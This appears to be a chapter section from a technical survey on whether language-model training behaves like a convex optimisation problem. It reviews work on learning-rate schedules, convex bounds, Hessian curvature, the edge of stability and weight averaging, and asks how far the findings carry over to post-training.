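A network can depart from its linearisation and still behave much like a convex problem during training. Researchers have looked for this behaviour in loss curves, in the inequalities behind convergence proofs and in the curvature of the loss. Most of their measurements come from pretraining, and some from mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training in which developers continue next-token training on a smaller, more carefully chosen mix of text. Few of the results below come from post-training.

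### From a learning-rate schedule to a loss curve

One popular schedule for the learning rate, or step size, keeps it constant for most of the run and then lowers it to zero in a "cooldown". In pretraining, the loss falls slowly during the constant phase and drops sharply once the cooldown begins.

Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, found that a theorem about convex functions predicts this shape. Defazio and colleagues had proved the theorem in 2023 for stochastic gradient descent. It doesn't require the loss to be smooth, and it applies to the last weights reached, whereas the $1/\sqrt T$ guarantee given earlier holds only for an average of the weights visited along the way. Let $\gamma_t$ be the learning rate at step $t$, $D$ the distance from the starting weights to a minimiser $\theta^*$,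 and $G$ a bound on the typical size of the gradients. After some algebra, the bound reads

$$\mathbb E[f(\theta_T)]-f(\theta^*)\;\le\;\frac{D^2}{2\sum_{t\le T}\gamma_t}+\frac{G^2}{2}\Big[\gamma_T+\sum_{t<T}\frac{\gamma_t^2}{\gamma_{t+1}+\dots+\gamma_T}\Big].$$

The first term shrinks as the sum of the learning rates grows, because the steps together have to cover the distance $D$. The second term measures noise. Each step adds noise in proportion to the square of its learning rate, and later steps average that noise away, which is why their learning rates appear in the denominator. At a constant learning rate, too few steps follow the last ones to average out their noise. A cooldown reduces this remaining noise by making those last steps small.

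Evaluating the bound at every step of a run gives a predicted loss curve for a learning-rate schedule. For a 50,000-step run with a cooldown over the last 20%, the bound falls from 5.4 to 4.3 between 40% and 80% of the run, and then to 2.2 during the cooldown, in units of $DG/\sqrt{50{,}000}$. The table gives the final bound for four schedules, each with the peak learning rate that minimises its bound.

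| Schedule over 50,000 steps | Final bound, in units of $DG/\sqrt T$ | Best peak learning rate, in units of $D/(G\sqrt T)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.52 | 0.28 |
| Constant, then cooldown over the last 20% | 2.16 | 0.51 |
| Cosine decay to zero | 2.06 | 0.97 |
| Linear decay to zero | 2.00 | 1.00 |

Schaipp and colleagues compared the predicted curves with the validation loss of a 210-million-parameter Llama-style model during pretraining. The shapes matched closely, including the sudden drop. The more common kind of bound, on the best loss seen so far, gave curves that looked nothing like the real ones.

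The drop depends on gradients that stay large. For $|u|$, the slope has size 1 however close $u$ is to the minimum, so with a constant learning rate the iterates keep jumping across the minimum until the rate is lowered. In simulations by Schaipp and colleagues, the drop was clearly visible only when $G$ did not shrink during training. They also reproduced the drop on a nonsmooth convex problem with two variables, so it does not require a neural network.

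### Using the theory to choose learning rates

The bound is also useful for choosing learning rates, which makes it less likely that the match in shape is a coincidence. It implies that the best peak learning rate for linear decay is about twice the best one for a 20% cooldown. Schaipp and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model for 50,000 steps with many combinations of learning rate and cooldown length, and the measured ratios followed the predicted curve almost exactly. Linear decay reached a validation loss of 2.9535, compared with 2.9660 for the best run with a 20% cooldown.

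They also used the bound to choose the learning rate for extending a finished run. The best learning rate is proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the number of training steps, so a rate tuned for 50,000 steps is too high for 100,000. Under the theory, the rate for the extra steps should be 52.5% of its original value if the run doubles in length, and 37.5% if it quadruples. These cuts lowered the final loss by about 0.01. Matching that improvement at the old rate would have taken about 6% more steps for the doubled run and 7% more for the quadrupled one.

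These experiments used AdamW, whereas the theorem covers plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Schaipp and colleagues saw the same behaviour when they trained image models with plain SGD, but they say they cannot explain why convex theory fits nonconvex training.

One possible reason real training runs can behave like convex problems is that the learning-rate schedule mostly affects the steep directions of the loss. Wen and colleagues hypothesise that the loss surface resembles a river valley, where large steps make the weights bounce between the steep walls and a cooldown lets them settle towards the river. If the river bends, the valley isn't convex, but its cross-section can be. Loss curves alone aren't enough to distinguish such a valley from a convex bowl.

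### When the constants are fitted

Nobody knows $D$, $G$ or the lowest attainable loss for a real network. In *Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I*, Bu, Xu and Mao (2026) replace them with three constants, which they fitted to half of each run's iterations and used to predict the loss on the other half. The predictions had an $R^2$ of at least 0.95 for a small image model and for GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, with different optimisers and four schedules each.

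They then looked at final losses. If the peak learning rate is proportional to $1/\sqrt T$ and the schedule ends in a suitable decay, the bound has the form

$$\text{final loss} \approx L_\infty + \frac{Q}{\sqrt T},$$

where $L_\infty$ and $Q$ are constants for a given model size. Bu and colleagues trained GPT-2 models for between 100 and 500,000 steps. The formula fitted well beyond about 2,500 steps and extrapolated to runs about 80 times as long as those used to fit it. They also report extrapolating over a factor of 70 in model size, from 0.1 to 7 billion parameters. What carries over between sizes is the learning-rate constant, since each size has its own $L_\infty$ and $Q$.

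High $R^2$ values are weak evidence for the exponent. If the loss above its floor really fell like $T^{-0.3}$, fitting a straight line in $1/\sqrt T$ to five runs, each twice as long as the last, would still give an $R^2$ of 0.994. Bu and colleagues also fitted published losses from DeepMind's Chinchilla study and found $R^2$ values of at least 0.978, but some of those fits used only three runs for a line with two free constants. The formula's success at extrapolation is more impressive because extrapolation is a harder test.

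The main objection is that a good fit supports the formula but not the theorem's premises. In the theorem, $D$ is a distance and $G$ a gradient size, so one could measure both and check the bound. Bu and colleagues instead fit them as free parameters and write that they "renounce the physical meaning" of the fitted constants, so the formula could hold for reasons unrelated to convexity. The fitted loss floors in the Chinchilla data show how loosely the constants correspond to anything physical. The floor is 2.016 for a model with 3 billion parameters and 2.106 for one with 4.5 billion, even though a larger model of the same kind should be able to reach a loss at least as low.

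A more detailed convex model makes similarly good predictions. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (Li and Maddison, 2026) models pretraining as stochastic gradient descent on a quadratic bowl whose curvatures follow a power law. A larger network corresponds to training more of the bowl's directions, and a larger batch to less noise. Li and Maddison fitted a few constants to small runs, then predicted the test losses of models with up to 2 billion parameters, at compute budgets up to 1,000 times larger than those of the small runs.

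Fitting runs with small batches, however, required making the learning rate shrink as the weights grow, which mimics layer normalisation. This correction is not part of the convex model. Normalisation makes a layer's output insensitive to the overall scale of the weights feeding into it, and a loss that depends only on the direction of those weights is convex only if it is constant. Along a line that misses the origin, the direction approaches a limit at each end, so the loss stays bounded, and a bounded convex function on a line is constant.

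### Testing the inequalities themselves

Convergence proofs use convexity through a few inequalities, which one can check along a real training path without determining whether the whole loss surface is convex. *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning* (Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky, 2024) reports such checks for BERT and GPT-2 pretraining and for image classifier training. These results are now mainly of historical interest, but they test the proofs' assumptions more directly than any loss curve does.

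One local test of convexity compared the weights from consecutive training steps. If the loss is convex, its tangent at the new weights must lie on or below the loss when both are evaluated at the previous weights. GPT-2 and an image model trained on CIFAR-10 passed consistently. BERT alternated between passing and failing, and a model trained on ImageNet failed throughout.

The global test compared the weights along the path with a fixed target $\theta^*$, for which they used the final weights of an earlier run. They computed

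$$\text{convexity ratio}=\frac{\sum_t \nabla f(\theta_t)\cdot(\theta_t-\theta^*)}{\sum_t \big[f(\theta_t)-f(\theta^*)\big]}.$$

The ratio is at least 1 for a convex loss if $\theta^*$ has a lower loss than the weights along the path. The usual proof still works if the ratio is between 0 and 1, but it gives a weaker bound, which is 10 times larger for a ratio of 0.1. The ratio stayed above 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and above 0.1 for BERT, but it was negative for GPT-2, so moving downhill took the weights away from $\theta^*$ on average.

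GPT-2 therefore looked convex from one step to the next but not in relation to its target. The choice of target may partly explain this. In the two-weight network, for example, a downhill step can lead away from one perfect solution and towards another. If the earlier GPT-2 run ended at a different but equivalent arrangement of weights, a negative ratio would show only that the loss isn't globally convex, which was already known from the permutation argument. The loss could still behave convexly around the solution that the later run was approaching.

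The local test is also easy to pass because, to a good approximation, it measures curvature only along the latest step, which is one direction out of more than 100 million.

Tran and colleagues found a further mismatch with smooth optimisation theory. In almost all their deep-learning experiments, after a step, moving slightly further in the same direction tended to increase the loss. On a parabola with curvature $\lambda$, a gradient step with learning rate $\gamma$ multiplies the distance to the minimum by $|1-\gamma\lambda|$. When $\gamma\lambda$ is between 1 and 2, each step overshoots the minimum but still lands closer to it, which produces the pattern they measured. The standard guarantee for smooth convex functions requires $\gamma\lambda\le1$. The nonsmooth theorem that Schaipp and colleagues used has no such limit, which may be one reason it describes training better.

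### Replacing the real loss with a convex one

A stricter test is to train on a convex approximation and see whether the resulting weights work in the real network. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026), Meterez, Nair and colleagues ran this test on a 150-million-parameter transformer pretrained on 3 billion tokens. They saved a checkpoint after every 10% of training, trained from each one on an approximate loss for another 10%, and evaluated the resulting weights in the original network. They carried over the optimiser's state and the learning-rate schedule from the original run.

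They tried two approximations, both convex by construction:

- The *linearised* version replaces the network with its first-order expansion around the checkpoint and keeps the cross-entropy loss.
- The *quadratic* version also replaces the cross-entropy with a parabola in every direction, using the Gauss–Newton matrix for its curvature.

The table shows how long each approximation predicted the fall in the loss to within 10%, as a percentage of the whole training run. The test lasted 10% of the run, so no entry can exceed 10.

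| Batch size and approximation | From 10% | From 30% | From 50% | From 70% | From 80% | From 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, linearised | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| 1, quadratic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 9.0 |
| 64, linearised | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 7.1 | 10.0 |
| 64, quadratic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| 1,024, linearised | 0.3 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 10.0 |
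| 1,024, quadratic | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 10.0 |

Early in training, both approximations fail almost immediately. Near the end, they hold for the whole test. The linearised version usually holds longer than the quadratic one, as expected, since it changes the original problem less.

The falling learning rate probably accounts for much of the improvement. Over the last tenth of these runs, it averages about a ninth of its peak, so the weights move much less. In runs with a constant learning rate, the approximations tracked the real loss very poorly. Meterez and colleagues suspect this is related to the edge of stability, described below. The result is therefore evidence that a network behaves like a convex problem for small steps late in training, and that convex problem changes from one checkpoint to the next.

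The quadratic bowl of Li and Maddison assumes that, at the start of training, the loss to be removed is concentrated in the directions of highest curvature. Meterez and colleagues measured the loss remaining at the end of training and found it spread much more evenly over the directions they could resolve. This doesn't refute the assumption, because gradient descent removes the loss in steep directions first, but the assumption remains untested at the start of training.

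### The edge of convexity

The quadratic approximation in that experiment leaves out the second term of the Hessian, which can have negative eigenvalues. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, measured the eigenvalues of the full Hessian after rescaling each weight as AdamW does. They examined over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 pretraining runs, with models of 43 to 787 million parameters. Negative curvature appeared consistently across model sizes, learning rates and batch sizes. After warm-up, the most negative eigenvalue was usually less than a tenth the size of the largest positive one.

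Cai and colleagues call this situation the *edge of convexity*. The Hessian is close to having no negative eigenvalues, but a quadratic model based on it still diverges at any learning rate. If the negative eigenvalue is $-\kappa$ and the learning rate is $\gamma$, each gradient step multiplies the displacement along its direction by $1+\gamma\kappa$. Suppose plain gradient descent uses the largest learning rate that is stable in the positive directions. If $\kappa$ is 0.1 times the largest positive eigenvalue, the displacement grows by 20% per step, or tenfold in about 13 steps. At a ratio of 0.01, tenfold growth still takes only about 116 steps.

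The real run stays stable because the curvature of the loss changes as the weights move. In the two-weight network, the loss along the line $a=b=s$ is $(s^2-1)^2$. The quadratic approximation at the saddle $(0,0)$ is $1-2s^2$, which falls without bound as $s$ grows from zero, but the real loss stops falling at $s=1$.

Both papers can therefore be right about quadratic models. The second-order expansion is more accurate very close to a checkpoint, but its directions of negative curvature eventually make it inaccurate. Dropping those directions gives a convex model that is less accurate at the checkpoint but more useful over thousands of steps, so its success doesn't show that the loss is locally convex.

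The two papers disagree about how large the negative curvature is. Meterez and colleagues also measured the full Hessian with Adam's rescaling, and found negative eigenvalues as large as the positive ones at a batch size of 64 and considerably larger at 1,024. Almost all of this negative curvature was in the first matrix of the feed-forward layers. They suggest it comes from hidden units that are almost never active. Adam divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, so a weight with gradients near zero can appear to have very large curvature.

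Different optimiser settings may explain part of the disagreement. Cai and colleagues used weight decay, which adds a small positive amount to every eigenvalue, and a short memory for gradient sizes. Meterez and colleagues used no weight decay and a memory covering 1% of the training tokens. The two groups also estimated the eigenvalues differently, so finding the cause would require measurements on the same checkpoints. Until then, negative curvature can safely be called small only in runs like those of Cai and colleagues.

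### The edge of stability

Gradient descent on a parabola diverges when the learning rate $\gamma$ times the curvature $\lambda$ exceeds 2. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues found that neural networks trained on the full dataset at every step tend to approach this limit. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is constant on a quadratic, rises until it reaches about $2/\gamma$ and then hovers there, while the loss keeps falling over longer periods. They called this the *edge of stability*.

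Cai and colleagues looked for the same effect in language-model pretraining. They added just enough of a quadratic penalty to cancel the negative curvature, then simulated training on the resulting local model at several learning rates. In one example, the simulation stayed stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the real learning rate and diverged at 1.2 times. Training was at or near the edge of stability at many checkpoints, but it moved away after a large enough cut in the learning rate, and it stayed away when the batch size was small.

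Meterez and colleagues dispute the finding about small batches. Cai and colleagues' simulations lasted at most 50 steps, which covers very little text at a small batch size, so they could have missed slow instabilities. When Meterez and colleagues ran their simulations for a fixed number of tokens, small-batch training was also within a factor of 2 of instability. The small-batch instability comes from noise in the curvature, which varies from batch to batch, and reducing the batch size can trigger divergence even when the learning rate is unchanged. Meterez and colleagues first had to remove the 1% of sequences with the most extreme curvature, because otherwise a single outlier made nearly every simulation diverge.

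Real training runs usually violate the step-size condition of smooth convex theory, $\gamma\le1/L$, which limits the learning rate to half the largest stable value. A proof for post-training that assumes this condition may therefore describe a run with a smaller learning rate than developers use.

### Curvature at 7 billion parameters

Hessian eigenvalues take a lot of compute to calculate for large models. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, use a measure that takes less. They search for the smallest learning rate $\gamma_c$ at which a step in the direction of the next update would raise the loss, which usually takes five or six loss evaluations. The *critical sharpness* is $2/\gamma_c$, which equals the curvature on a parabola.

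Across the public checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, critical sharpness fell quickly at the start of pretraining. It then rose through the rest of pretraining and all of mid-training, while the learning rate declined. The same pattern appears in small networks, where curvature grows whenever a lower learning rate allows it.

Critical sharpness cannot show whether the loss is convex. For plain gradient descent on a quadratic, it is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, each weighted by the share of the squared gradient along its eigenvector. If 95% of the weight fell on directions with curvature 100 and 5% on directions with curvature −10, the average would be 94.5, even though the loss would not be convex.

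Kalra and colleagues also adapted the measure to forgetting. They computed an update from one dataset and asked how far the weights could move along it before the loss on another dataset rose. Let $\Delta$ be the direction in which the update lowers the new loss, so that a step changes the weights by $-\gamma\Delta$, and let $g_1$ and $H_1$ be the gradient and Hessian of the old loss. To second order, the limit is

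$$\gamma_c = \frac{2\,g_1\cdot\Delta}{\Delta^\top H_1\Delta},$$

provided both the numerator and the denominator are positive. The limit therefore depends on whether the two objectives agree as well as on curvature. If the update directly opposes the old objective, even the smallest step raises the old loss.

In their experiment, the update came from a mixture of mathematical text and web text from pretraining. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, the relative sharpness was about ten times as high for the web text as for the other evaluation tasks. The limits for the different tasks were closest to each other when about 70% of the mixture was web text. They then trained the model on 1 billion tokens at different mixtures and learning rates. About 60% web text gave the best balance between GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and MMLU. GSM8K scores were highest with less web text and larger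 steps, but this lowered MMLU scores.

Kalra and colleagues call this fine-tuning, but the objective was still next-token prediction on a text mixture, which is closer to mid-training than to SFT on a set of responses. Their experiment still directly measures the conflict between objectives that determines forgetting in the log-linear model.

### Averaging separately trained weights

Theus and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models independently and found a high loss barrier between them, which would be impossible if the loss were convex. Models that start from the same checkpoint can be much more compatible.

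In *Trajectory Soup*, Huang, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested this in mid-training by starting several runs from one pretrained checkpoint and varying the data order, learning rate, batch size, schedule or optimiser. They averaged good checkpoints within each run, then interpolated between the averages from two runs. The best interpolated weights had a lower validation loss than either average.

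In a quadratic bowl, the loss at the midpoint between two sets of weights is lower than the average loss of the two ends by $\frac18 d^\top Hd$, where $d$ is the difference between the weights and $H$ is the Hessian. Two equally good models on opposite sides of the bottom therefore have a better model between them. Huang and colleagues use a local quadratic model to divide each run's excess loss into a systematic part and a random part. Averaging the weights of four independent runs cuts the random part to a quarter but leaves any error the runs all share.

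The evidence for a shared convex basin covers only the weights that were compared. The comparison included only runs whose training loss was within 1% of the baseline's, so it was less likely to include runs that had left the basin. Low loss between two points also doesn't rule out negative curvature in other directions. The experiment does show that runs that move in quite different directions can stay compatible, as long as they start from the same pretrained checkpoint.

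### How much of this applies to post-training?

Bu and colleagues also tested their $1/\sqrt T$ formula on SFT. They fine-tuned small, medium and large versions of GPT-2 on E2E, a dataset of short descriptions generated from structured facts, training either all the weights or a rank-4 LoRA correction. In both cases, the final losses followed a straight line when plotted against $1/\sqrt T$. The same was true of a vision–language model with about 1 billion parameters when it was fine-tuned for more than about 2,000 steps. These models are small, and the result concerns average loss, so it does not show whether the trained models give good responses.

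The formula may also fail when SFT repeats a small dataset. Bu and colleagues trained an image model for up to 820 passes over its data, and once the model had overfitted, the formula still predicted the training loss but not the test loss. Developers often make several passes over an SFT dataset, whereas in pretraining they usually use most text only once or a few times.

Chen and colleagues (2025), cited by Kalra and colleagues, found that models stay in the same basin when fine-tuning preserves their earlier abilities. The long, nearly straight weight paths in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (see the previous section) also suggest that a run can continue for hundreds of steps without meeting a barrier. Neither result measures the curvature of the loss in other directions. The Hessian measurements by Cai and colleagues and by Meterez and colleagues come only from pretraining,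 so they don't show how much negative curvature a DPO or reinforcement learning run encounters.

SFT may resemble the end of pretraining, where the convex approximations worked best, because it starts from a trained model, usually with a low learning rate, and often uses few tokens. In Meterez and colleagues' experiment, the approximations were accurate over windows of up to 300 million tokens, while an SFT run on 24,000 short examples may use fewer than 10 million. However, those windows continued training on the same kind of text, whereas SFT switches to new data. Curvature is also high at the end of a run with a decaying learning rate, so an SFT run that raises the learning rate again could be unstable, or nearly so, from the start.

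In preference learning and reinforcement learning, the training problem could be nonconvex even if the network's logits changed exactly linearly with its weights, because DPO's loss, and often PPO's, is not convex in the token logits.
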